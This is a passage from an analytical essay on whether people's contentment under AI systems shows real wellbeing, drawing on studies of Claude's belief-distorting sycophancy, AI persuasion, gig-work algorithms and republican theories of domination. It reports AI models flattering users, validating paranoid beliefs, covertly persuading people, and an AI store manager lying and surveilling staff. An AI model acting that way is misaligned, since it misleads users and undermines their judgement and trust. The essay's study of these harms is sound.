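| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above baseline | Below baseline |
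| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 | Above baseline | Below baseline |

At 100 million conversations a day, even a rate this low would mean about 76,000 conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

Claude most often distorted users' beliefs by agreeing too readily. Some users believed that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them, and Claude treated ordinary coincidences as proof. In other conversations, Claude called a partner "toxic" or wrote complete messages for users to send to people they loved. Users generally asked for this. In its summary of the study, Anthropic emphasised that users were voluntarily handing over their judgement rather than being passively manipulated.

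The approval figures come from more than 500,000 conversations that users marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues compared the share of thumbs up in each group with the share in the whole sample. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, and to those with signs that they had actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own.

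A likely explanation is that people rate a conversation poorly only when they can see that something went wrong. Someone who loses a friend after sending a message written by Claude can see the harm, and some users wrote things like "it wasn't me". Someone who now believes in a conspiracy feels they finally understand what is going on, so they have no reason to complain. If so, approval is least informative about harms people can't detect, as with the undiagnosed illnesses in the Indian surveys.

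The figures don't prove this, though. Part of the contrast follows from how the study identified actual distortion. It often relied on expressions of regret as evidence that people had acted against their values, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. A user who did the same thing without regretting it would not appear in that group.

The figures also do not show that distortion causes approval. People who leave ratings are not typical users, and each rating covers a whole conversation rather than one reply. Lonely or distressed people may be more likely to have such conversations and also more likely to be grateful for any answer. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people's short-term preferences may conflict with their long-term interests, but they also suggest that people may simply have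 a robust wish to defer.

They also tested whether Anthropic's training would reward disempowering replies. They sampled up to 32 replies from Claude to each of 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowerment, then selected the one scored highest by a preference model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer. Choosing from more replies did not much change the share of selected replies that were disempowering. That is better than the thumbs data alone would suggest, but it means that the preference model did little to discourage these replies.

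In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with Anthropic's release of new models, but it was gradual, and users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The study can't separate these causes.

### Advice that takes your side

Experiments can come closer to showing cause and effect, because researchers decide which replies people get. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them too much.

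The researchers first compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models approved of users' actions 49% more often. One set of 2,000 cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged against the user in every case, but the models sided with the user 51% of the time on average. The news site The Decoder describes one person who had hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular Reddit reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

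In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read either a reply that took their side or one that didn't. In the other, people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model over eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were among participants who got the flattering replies.

| | Imagined conflict, varying the tone of the reply (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varying its stated source (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
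|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants also rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher for quality. They trusted the flattering model more and were more likely to say they would use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair", although it was only repeating their own view. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the flattering one.

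A single conversation can make people more satisfied with their own behaviour and with the adviser while the quarrel continues. The other person in the quarrel never rates the conversation. A developer who looked only at user ratings would conclude that the flattering model was better.

The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison because participants often took neutral replies as approval, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. The criticism may have made the other group feel guiltier. All the participants lived in the United States. The experiments measured what people intended to do after one conversation, not whether they made up with anyone or how satisfied they were with life.

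Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, argue that companies should offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term wellbeing. Users could choose between an assistant that carries out requests, one that thinks a problem through with them, and a coach that challenges them. Developers would measure whether people later regretted a decision or made progress towards their goals, instead of whether they liked the last reply.

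This would probably reduce flattery that people come to regret. But Carroll and colleagues' analysis suggests that longer-term goals also give a system more opportunities to change people. A coach could reduce regret by giving better advice or by teaching people never to reconsider their choices. Goals people wrote down before they started would be harder to game than regret, and so would measures that don't depend on their feelings, such as whether they still speak to their sister.

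### One conversation or eight weeks

Besides flattering people's existing views, AI systems are good at changing them, at least in experiments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) paired people with either an AI model or a human, without telling them which. The humans included champion debaters and professional political canvassers. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that, over almost 20,000 conversations, the models moved people's views on policy about 5 points further than the experts did.

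People can also think well of a system that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. They told the AI to argue for or against the theory, and it substantially moved people in both directions. Participants who heard arguments for the theory found the AI more informative and collaborative than the others did, and reported more trust in AI. This experiment supports the pattern in the Claude data, where people who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings.

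Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. People's belief in the conspiracies went back down when a later conversation corrected the false claims.

All these experiments measure what happens when someone sets out to discuss a topic with an AI. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

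Eight weeks of hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments probably exaggerate the threat to democracy, because chatbots can't force people to take part in a debate.

Tadepalli goes further and says there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects real influence to be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which deceives people to avoid that scrutiny. The large effect in the eight-week study came from persuasion in Simon's sense. The hidden arguments may have been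 sound, but their purpose was secret, so by the definition used here they were manipulation.

People can be harder to persuade when they know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used 60 British policy questions on which AI had been especially persuasive in earlier research. Participants who first saw a card disclosing the chatbot's intention to persuade them and its exact instructions were persuaded less. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering advice changed people's judgements equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a person. Telling people what a system is trying to do may therefore help more than telling them it is an AI, although no single experiment has compared the two.

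The eight-week result is reassuring about a chatbot that occasionally argues with people. If the effect kept growing at the same rate, which nobody has shown, it would reach about 6.5 points in a year. But the result is weaker evidence about flattery, because the chatbot argued against what people already thought. The researchers also gave the chatbot instructions and did not train it on whether they worked, so it could not find more effective messages by trial and error.

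### Power that prevents complaints

Steven Lukes, whose remark about shaping people's desires Elster disputed, developed the idea in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). People usually notice power when someone wins an open dispute, but powerful people can also keep a dispute from coming to a vote. Lukes argued that power may work earlier still, by shaping how people see things and what they want so that they have no grievance. They may be unable to imagine an alternative, or may regard the existing order as natural.

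Lukes took an example from the political scientist Matthew Crenson, who compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago began to control air pollution in 1949. Gary, which depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, waited until 1962. The company's reputation for power discouraged people from raising the issue, so it barely had to oppose controls. Lukes accepted that anyone making such a claim has to show what people would otherwise have wanted or done, and how the powerful party prevented it.

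Much of the evidence on flattery doesn't fit this pattern, because flattering systems often create grievances. Claude agreed with people who thought their relatives were plotting against them, and participants in Cheng's experiments became more certain that the other person was at fault. These systems do seem to prevent dissatisfaction with the systems themselves. The clearest case is the retrained booking model, which kept travellers from learning that they had something to complain about, but those travellers were simulated. Claude users who had adopted false beliefs and still pressed thumbs up may be a case involving real people, though nobody knows what they would have thought after a different conversation.

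Anthropic points out that users asked for these answers, but that would not settle the matter for Lukes, who was interested in people who go along willingly. Still, asking a chatbot whether your boyfriend is manipulative is very different from accepting its rule, since users can close the window and ask a friend.

The eight-week experiment includes the comparison Lukes asked for, because the group with the ordinary chatbot shows what people would have thought without the hidden arguments. The experiment is the best evidence against the idea that today's chatbots can quietly remove people's political objections. But U.S. Steel's influence in Gary came from how many people there needed the company, not from argument.

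None of these experiments gave the AI control over anything its users needed. The town's system could close the council, never mention it again, and leave residents to get used to the loss, as people did with San Francisco's ban on plastic bottles. Residents can ignore a chatbot whose opinions they dislike, but they can't ignore a system that decides when they see a doctor, so they have a much stronger reason to come to accept it.

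## How satisfied are people whose work is directed by algorithms?

Software already decides which jobs some workers get and how much they earn. These workers are the closest existing case of people managed by machines, and the evidence about how they feel is mixed. Many ride-hailing drivers say they like the work, but in European surveys, people who take directions from algorithms tend to report more stress and less autonomy.

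### What an algorithmic manager does

Algorithmic management means that software makes decisions a human manager would otherwise make. On ride-hailing apps such as Uber and Lyft, software assigns work by matching drivers to passengers within seconds, and sets pay by adjusting fares to demand. It evaluates drivers using passengers' star ratings and how smoothly the drivers brake. It may discipline drivers who turn down too many rides by giving them worse ones, and drivers whose ratings fall too low lose access to the app, which the companies call deactivation.

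Lindsey Cameron, a management professor at Wharton, drove part-time for Uber for three years without speaking to an employee. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *How Algorithmic Management Is Changing Gig Work*, she recalled sitting in the rain in Washington for three hours without a single ride. Uber's support service told her that nothing was wrong, then apologised the next day for a fault. A driver she interviewed lost access for three days and couldn't pay a utility bill because the system had confused him with someone else.

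Such software has spread well beyond ride-hailing, though much of it is simpler than what people now call AI. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed workers in every EU country in 2024 and 2025. According to its report *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), 24% of workers got their schedules from an automated system and 21% got their tasks from one. Only 2% worked under strong forms of both digital monitoring and algorithmic management.

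Surveys of employers produce much higher figures. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports on a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firm provided at least one of 15 algorithmic management tools, compared with 76% to 81% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. These figures don't contradict the lower European ones, because a firm counts even if it uses only one tool on a few employees.

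### What the surveys say about working conditions

Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) used the EU survey to examine how people's working conditions were related to the software their employers used. Workers under algorithmic management had less autonomy, found it harder to take breaks and reported more stress. The links were strongest where software directed how people did their tasks and how fast, and conditions tended to be worse for workers subject to several practices at once.

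*Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), based on the same survey, found the negative associations almost entirely in Central and Eastern Europe, while job quality in Western Europe was generally no worse under algorithmic management. It suggested that labour market institutions explain the difference. These are comparisons between workers at one time, so some employers may have introduced the software in jobs that were already stressful. Stress and autonomy are also not the same as satisfaction, since a surgeon can be stressed and love the job.

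Workers on online platforms, such as freelance programmers and translators, work under much closer control. *Algorithmic control* (2026), by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, reports on almost 4,000 of them in 15 countries. About 78% said that a platform tracked their time, and 53% said that it monitored their screens. Eurofound classed 43% as working under "comprehensive control", which combines heavy surveillance, rankings, little choice of tasks and penalties for poor performance.

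*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez and colleagues, 2025) reports that managers in the OECD's survey often thought the tools improved their decisions and their own job satisfaction, although they also worried about unclear accountability and workers' health. A manager's satisfaction with the software is weak evidence of how the people it directs feel.

### Drivers who like a poor job

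Cameron studied ride-hailing drivers for several years and published her main findings in *Administrative Science Quarterly* in 2024. Her earlier paper, *"Making Out" While Driving* (2022), describes the fieldwork. She conducted 136 interviews with 63 drivers in 23 North American cities, speaking to many of them two or three times. The study also drew on 160 hours of driving and notes from 112 rides as a passenger.

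She had expected to hear about exploitation, but she told Knowledge at Wharton that many drivers "really liked it". Some earned more than they had at Walmart or a petrol station, and they enjoyed choosing their own hours. She calls this a "good bad job", meaning one that people find attractive and meaningful in ways that hide its problems. For example, drivers may not have full insurance cover while they wait for a ride, and they aren't guaranteed the minimum wage.

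*Selling the self* (Cameron, Conzon and Lam, 2025) reports that nearly one in seven American platform workers earned less than the federal minimum wage, and that three in five had lost earnings because of technical problems with an app. About 30% relied on food assistance, twice the rate among comparable service workers.

Drivers saw the job's faults. Some kept their own accounts because they didn't trust the app to pay them correctly, and one said the company didn't care about its drivers. So Cameron had to explain why people put so much effort into work they could see was poor in some ways.

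Cameron's explanation is that the software divides the work into many small choices. In a typical shift, she told Knowledge at Wharton, a driver may complete only a dozen rides but interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times. The driver decides whether to accept a ride, which route to take, whether to chat and how to rate the passenger. Cameron calls these choices "small but real". None of them affects how the company sets fares or when it deactivates a driver.

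Some drivers followed the app's suggestions closely, hoping that it would pay off. Others tried to manipulate it by switching it off and on, or by declining rides until the price rose. One driver waited outside college dormitories on the day before Thanksgiving and kept declining trips to the airport until the fare rose from $40 to $160. Both groups felt they were using their own judgement, and both stayed on the road, as the company wants.

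Cameron calls the result consent, by which she means that people comply with the rules enthusiastically, even though nobody asked the drivers to approve them.

In 1979 the sociologist Michael Burawoy described how machine operators in an American factory, who earned extra for beating a set quota, made a game of it that they called "making out". Some were happy with 125% of the quota, while others sulked below 140%, the ceiling that everyone recognised. Minotakis (2026), in *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy*, explains that workers absorbed in the game took its rules for granted. Delivery riders play a comparable game when they look for the best place to wait or guess how many offers they can safely refuse. But the app doesn't show them the rules, so they have to work them out alone and in competition with one another.

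Drivers judged their success in different ways. Some tried to please passengers by offering water, listening sympathetically or decorating the car with fairy lights, and checked their ratings constantly. One spent two months trying to get from 4.8 to 4.9, which brought no concrete benefit. These drivers generally trusted the algorithm and called it "fair". Others tried to earn as much as possible for each hour on the road. The app didn't show them whether they were succeeding, so they kept spreadsheets, and some drove away from the areas it recommended.

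The same software therefore left some drivers on good terms with the company and others suspicious of it, partly because the first group wanted something the app could measure. A manager could raise satisfaction by giving people a score and plenty of chances to improve it. The town's system could let residents make dozens of real decisions a week, about things like their appointment times, the colour of the stairwell and the film on Friday night, but none about the budget. It could also thank the most active residents each month.

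Such satisfaction may not last. Cameron's summary of the project, *Remanufacturing Consent*, calls consent based on choice "more pervasive, but also more fragile" than the older kind. Some people may also keep driving because of luck. In a survey reported by the San Francisco Public Press, 78% of drivers agreed that driving for Uber felt like gambling, with the occasional good fare keeping them going.

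### Handing decisions to a machine

People choose to become drivers, so those who dislike being managed by algorithms may never start. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to a human or machine manager.

An early study, *Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human–robot teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015), varied how much say a person and a robot had in dividing up a team's tasks. The robot divided them better than a human worker did, and people preferred to hand over control, though they still valued human teammates more than robotic ones. But handing over control meant giving up very little, since everyone wanted to finish the job quickly and the robot had no power over anyone's pay.

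Later experiments have had mixed results. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes one in which online workers reported similar motivation, fairness and willingness to continue under AI and human managers. In a survey by the same researchers, however, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. In another set of five studies, some with a manager built on the language model GPT-3, participants felt they had lower status and reported more negative emotions under algorithmic management.

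Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) used more realistic stakes in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*. They gave 382 Minecraft players three ten-minute attempts to make an iron pickaxe. After each attempt, a manager rated the player as a beginner (no pay), intermediate (20 cents) or advanced (50 cents). The manager was a skilled human player, a human advised by an AI, an AI that followed rules written by people, or an AI trained on people's ratings of gameplay videos.

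| Manager | Average pay per attempt | Fairness, compared with human | Motivation, compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | – | – |
| Human advised by AI | 26 cents | −0.31 | −0.04 |
| Rule-based AI | 18 cents | About 0 | −0.07 |
| AI trained on video ratings | 11 cents | −0.41* | −0.14* |

*Statistically significant. Differences are regression estimates on the study's own scales.*

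Based on how players had rated their own skill beforehand, they should have earned about 28 cents per attempt. The rule-based AI paid them 18 cents, yet they found it as fair as the human managers. When a human manager rated players lower than they had rated themselves, they thought the evaluation was much less fair. This reaction was weaker with the rule-based AI, probably because people feel less disrespected by a low mark from a machine. The reaction returned when a human delivered marks that the AI had influenced.

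Dong and colleagues call this a blind spot that could allow "silent exploitation". That may be too strong, because nobody established how good the players were. The human managers also rated 46% of attempts as advanced, while only 31% of players had rated themselves that highly. The finding about motivation is also less certain than the paper's title suggests. The true effect of the rule-based AI could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.05, a range that includes the fall caused by the harsher AI.

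Still, the fairness result matters for the town. The players had no time to get used to low pay, and the unhappy ones hadn't left, so they seem to have minded a poor result less because a machine gave it to them. If people react the same way to government, residents might accept a smaller flat more calmly from the system than from a housing officer, and dissatisfaction would be a weaker check on the system. But the experiment lasted only about 40 minutes, and players couldn't talk to each other. Delivery riders who compare their pay may well get angry together.

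### AI agents that hire people

In 2026 some AI systems began hiring workers as well as managing them. The company Andon Labs runs small businesses with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Fortune (2026) reports that when the company's café needed a barista, the agent advertised the job, screened the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers. At the company's shop in San Francisco, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers.

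PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna, the AI managing the shop, made odd mistakes. It falsely told a reporter that the shop sold tea, claimed to have signed the lease, and tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan. Luna also monitored its employees. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) classifies the episode as an incident that harmed workers' rights.

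Two employees are too few to show much about how people feel under an AI boss, and these two are unusually protected. Andon Labs itself employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. If they are content, that may be partly because humans remain responsible for them.

### Three readings of a satisfied driver

If a survey finds that most drivers are satisfied, the simplest explanation is that the job is good, or at least better than their alternatives. Cameron accepts drivers' own accounts and points out that many had been choosing between jobs in warehouses, factories and petrol stations. For someone who has been in prison or whose foreign qualifications aren't recognised, being able to earn at all may be a real gain.

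Another possibility is that drivers' expectations have fallen. Someone who trained as an engineer abroad might at first be ashamed of driving and later, with the same pay and passengers, call it a decent job. This would be an adaptive preference. The preference could also have formed before the first ride, during a year of rejected applications, and a study that began when the driver started work would then miss it.

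Surveys may also find that most drivers are satisfied because the dissatisfied ones have quit. Cameron, Conzon and Lam report that the typical driver stays for less than six months. Suppose 100 people start driving every month. Eighty dislike it and leave after three months, and the other 20 like it and stay for three years. Once the numbers settle, 240 dissatisfied drivers (80 × 3) and 720 satisfied ones (20 × 36) will be working at any time. A survey would find that 75% of drivers were satisfied, although only 20% of those who tried the job liked it.

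These invented figures also show how two reports that seem to conflict could both be right. UCLA's *More than a Gig* (2018) surveyed current drivers and found that many were staying longer and that close to half had no other job. Most people who start driving may quit soon even if most drivers on the road on a given day have been driving for years.

Cameron's sample is probably skewed in the same way. Her drivers had been working for an average of 14 months when she first met them, and she found about half of them by hailing rides, which favours people who drive a lot. Only 36 of the original 63 took part in the third round of interviews. Their accounts are no less sincere for this, but they can't represent people who gave up in the second month. Eurofound saw signs of similar sorting among online workers. Platforms monitored the screens of 38% of those aged 50 to 65, compared with 57% of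 those under 35, perhaps because older workers could choose less intrusive platforms.

Many people also quit for reasons unrelated to the job, such as finishing a degree, so high turnover doesn't prove that most drivers were unhappy. To distinguish between the three readings, researchers would have to survey people repeatedly, starting in their first week and continuing after they quit. The invented scores below, out of 10, show what they might find.

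| | Stayers, first week | Stayers, after a year | Quitters, first week |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job is good | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Expectations fell | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| The dissatisfied left | 8 | 8 | 3 |

A survey taken after a year would record only the 8s in the middle column. The interpretations differ only in the other two columns, although real data would probably show a mixture.

A rise in satisfaction from 5 to 8 could also mean that drivers had learned where to find good fares. Researchers could check this by tracking drivers' hourly earnings and asking them each year what pay they would accept and what work they hoped to be doing in five years. If earnings stayed flat while hopes shrank, lower expectations would be the better explanation. The platforms already know when each driver joined, what they earned and when they stopped, so researchers would mostly need to add a few questions and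 get the addresses of drivers who left.

A trial could offer some randomly chosen drivers a steady job with a human manager at the same pay. Turning it down would be good evidence that a driver liked their current work. If most accepted, their earlier satisfaction probably reflected a lack of better options.

### Quitting a job and leaving a society

None of this carries over directly to a whole population that can't leave an AI-governed society. The satisfaction rate among drivers rises when unhappy ones quit, but unhappy residents who couldn't leave would still be counted. In the example above, if the 80 who disliked driving had to continue and never changed their minds, satisfaction would be 20% instead of 75%.

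But people who couldn't leave might well change their minds, since people tend to warm to restrictions they regard as final. If nobody can leave the town, unhappy people leaving can't explain the 92%. That rules out one of the three readings and makes lowered expectations a more serious alternative to the reading that life there is good.

Quitting also puts pressure on the manager. A ride-hailing company that cuts pay too far runs short of drivers, so it has a reason to keep the job bearable even if no driver complains. A system governing a town that nobody could leave would not face this pressure.

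Drivers also have the protection of courts, unions and votes, all of which a governing AI might control. The difference between Eastern and Western Europe suggests that these protections may matter as much as the software.

The closest comparison may be with drivers who can hardly afford to quit, such as those with a car loan and no other income. Cameron, Conzon and Lam note that the skills people learn on one platform, such as how to exploit Uber's surge pricing, are often useless elsewhere. That also makes it harder to leave. Researchers could follow these drivers alongside others who drive for extra money, and see whether those who depend on the work grow more satisfied without earning more.

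## Can contentment show that people's dignity is respected?

A driver who likes the work can lose it overnight because the software mistakes them for someone else. Many people would call that undignified, even if the driver doesn't mind. The argument from contentment implies that this reaction is mistaken, since it concludes that people's dignity is intact if they fare well and don't object.

Whether contentment shows that people's dignity is respected depends on what dignity rests on. It could rest on a worth that every person has, a standing that protects people from one another's power, self-respect, or the feeling of being respected. Sincere contentment is fair evidence that people feel respected, but much weaker evidence that their dignity is respected in the other senses.

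### Worth that no opinion can change

For most of its history, "dignity" meant the high rank that nobles and bishops had and their servants did not, although Cicero had already written of "the dignity of the human race", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant gave the most influential account of dignity as something everyone has. He was partly answering Thomas Hobbes, who thought a person's worth was the price others would pay to use their powers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant agreed that people have a price if we regard them as useful animals. But he held that as beings who can reason and set their own ends, they are "exalted above all price".

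On the usual reading of Kant, dignity is a worth that doesn't depend on anyone's wants or feelings and that nobody can lose. The right response to it is respect, which rules out treating a person merely as a means. Someone who takes a taxi uses the driver as a means, which is fine, but it would be wrong to treat the driver as if they had no other value.

If nobody can lose their dignity, the town's contented residents still have theirs, but so do the inmates of a prison camp. The argument therefore needs to show that the system respects the residents' dignity, not only that they still have it. That depends on how the system treats them and why.

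Contentment can't prove that people's dignity is respected. If an AI system put a happiness drug in the water supply, everyone would be content, but the system would have bypassed their reason. Tasioulas (2022) uses the example of such a drug in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* to argue against theories that equate wellbeing with a passive state such as pleasure. Discontent doesn't prove disrespect either, since a patient may be furious with a doctor who politely refuses to prescribe antibiotics for a cold.

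Contentment can still be evidence of some kinds of respect. Some philosophers think respect only requires us not to do certain things, such as humiliating people or interfering with their efforts to govern their own conduct. Others add positive duties, such as trying to see the world from people's own point of view. Residents would probably notice if the system humiliated them, so their contentment is some evidence that it doesn't. It is much weaker evidence that the system leaves them to govern their own conduct, because people can get used to losing that freedom.

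It is also unclear who would be disrespecting the people under AI management. A flood can ruin a town without disrespecting anyone. If the AI system is no more of an agent than a flood, any disrespect comes from the people who installed it. If residents gradually came to depend on the system, one convenience at a time, there may be nobody to blame.

Tasioulas thinks something can still be missing. Most of us don't mind who or what finds a tumour, as long as the diagnosis is right. A criminal sentence is different, even if a machine would be less biased than a human judge, because the machine doesn't share in human solidarity and can't answer for its decision as a fellow citizen could. The town's system makes both kinds of decision, and a single question about satisfaction covers them all.

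### The prisoner and the jailer

The philosopher Philip Pettit ties a person's standing to freedom. In his view, which belongs to the republican tradition in political thought, people are free when nobody dominates them, not merely when others happen to leave them alone. This freedom lets them meet one another as equals. Pettit argues for this view by extending an argument of Isaiah Berlin's.

Hobbes held that people are free if nothing stops them from doing what they want to do. On this view, a locked door makes a prisoner unfree only if he wants to leave. If he would rather stay, he is free, because the door doesn't stop him from doing anything he wants to do.

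Berlin thought it absurd to define freedom as being able to do what one wants, because a prisoner could then free himself by ceasing to want to leave. He had the same worry about conditioning people to lose their desires. So he concluded that freedom requires the door to be open whether or not the prisoner wants to go through it.

Pettit adds a second prisoner, who still wants to leave. He wins the jailer's favour by laughing at his jokes and asking after his children, until the jailer leaves the door unlocked. Both options are now open, so on Berlin's view he is free. Pettit thinks this is as absurd as the first case. If a prisoner can't free himself by changing what he wants, he can't free himself by charming the jailer either. To be free, he needs the door to be open whatever he wants and whatever anyone else wants him to do.

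| The prisoner | Free on Hobbes's view? | On Berlin's? | On Pettit's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to leave, door locked | No | No | No |
| No longer wants to leave, door locked | Yes | No | No |
| Has charmed the jailer, door unlocked | Yes | Yes | No |
| Released, and nobody holds a key | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A defender of Berlin can argue that the cases differ. The prisoner who gave up wanting to leave is still locked in, whereas the charmer has gained something by flattery, because he can walk out. The defender can also explain what is wrong with depending on the jailer's favour. The charmer can't both go out and insult the jailer, so he has fewer options than a released man.

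This explanation works only if the jailer needs flattering. If he is simply kind and would leave the door open however rude the prisoner was, Berlin's defender has to say that the prisoner is as free as anybody, while Pettit would say that the prisoner is still in the jailer's power. The dispute therefore matters most for rulers who are reliably good to people, like the system in the town.

On either view, the first prisoner's contentment is not evidence that he is free. A resident who no longer wants a say in the budget is like that prisoner, and a resident who has persuaded the system to be generous is like the charmer.

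### A friendly superintelligence

Robert Sparrow has applied Pettit's view of domination to Minsky's remark about pets. In Pettit's view, someone dominates you to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in choices you are in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces it to follow your interests as you judge them. Laws interfere with people constantly, but they don't dominate citizens who can effectively contest them.

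Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only for our own good would still be a benevolent dictator, and that people who can act as they wish only because a dictator allows it are not free. Power is compatible with freedom only if those who hold it listen to people and justify what they do in terms people accept. People who remain unconvinced must also be able to stop them, in the last resort by overthrowing the government. A system that paid close attention to the town's forum would meet the first condition but not the second.

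Perhaps people could make the decisions and the AI could carry them out. Sparrow sees some merit in this, since AI can certainly be a useful tool. But writers on superintelligence usually assume that such an AI could outwit any human attempt to limit it. If so, it would follow people's decisions only for as long as it wanted to.

The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI guaranteed never to want anything against our interests. Sparrow admits that this pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but holds that people would remain subject to the AI's whims as long as it could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if it could not come to want to harm them. Sparrow doubts that we could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that an AI whose desires were fixed that way would count as an agent. Fixing its motives would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of our interests.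 Sparrow concludes that anyone who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously has strong reason to halt the research that might produce it.

Much depends here on the word "could". A large enough group of armed neighbours could overpower any of us, and an army could seize the government tomorrow. Republicans don't conclude that nobody is free, because they consider how hard such a thing would be and who would get in the way. If domination comes in degrees, an AI that was much less likely to turn on people than an army might dominate them less. Sparrow could answer that a superintelligence needs nobody's cooperation, whereas a general has to win over thousands of soldiers, any of whom may refuse.

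In the town, that depends on how well residents could manage without the system. If they kept a second boiler house and a few doctors of their own, they could switch it off and still have heat and some medical care. Its power over them would then shrink, even if its motives stayed the same.

The system may also have freed residents from domination by one another, which Pettit counts as well as domination by governments. A woman who stayed with a violent husband because he paid the rent now has a flat in her own name, and nobody in the town has to please a landlord. If she is content for that reason, her contentment reflects a real gain in freedom, even though she is now subject to a power she can't check.

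### Looking power in the eye

Pettit's eyeball test, an everyday test of standing, asks whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow points out that it directly shows only whether people feel dominated. To infer from this whether they are dominated, we have to assume that people usually have an accurate sense of their relationships, and adaptation puts that assumption in doubt.

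Suppose that 95% of people whom nobody dominates feel at ease with those in charge, compared with 40% of people under a new and unchecked power. A person's ease is then reasonable evidence that they are free, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. After thirty years of comfortable housing, the share at ease under the unchecked power may have risen to 90%. The ratio would then be about 1.06, and ease would be almost no evidence of freedom. Unease would still be informative, because it would be twice as common among dominated people (10% against 5%).

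Sparrow expects people to try to please a superintelligence, much as dogs and cats try to please the people who feed them, and to find it hard to make plans while worrying how it will react. If the town's residents softened their complaints or avoided asking about certain subjects, that would be a sign of domination, whatever they told the survey. But complaining bluntly and asking freely would be only weak evidence that they weren't dominated, since a well-kept cat can be bold with its owner even though the owner can have it put to sleep.

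It would be better to directly test residents' power to overturn decisions. Independent reviewers could find decisions the system got wrong, have the affected residents contest them, count how many the system reversed, and check whether it had any choice about reversing them.

### The deferential wife

In *Servility and self-respect*, first published in 1973, the philosopher Thomas Hill (1991) asked what is wrong with people who defer to others even when nobody has power over them. One of his examples, the deferential wife, buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants. She moves to a new city for his career and considers her friendships insignificant by comparison. She isn't afraid of him, and he doesn't defer to her in return. She is happy, and "quite glad, and proud" to serve him.

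Hill was puzzled that this seems morally defective, because if she sacrifices only her own interests, nobody else has a right to complain. His answer was that she fails to understand her equal rights as a human being, or undervalues them. Stark (1997), in *The Rationality of Valuing Oneself*, describes Hill as arguing that this violates a duty to oneself. People don't have to earn basic respect, so a modest opinion of one's talents is no reason to give it up. Hill (2012), in *Self-respect reconsidered*, accepts that the account doesn't cover every failure of self-respect, since people can understand their rights and still fail to respect themselves for their merits.

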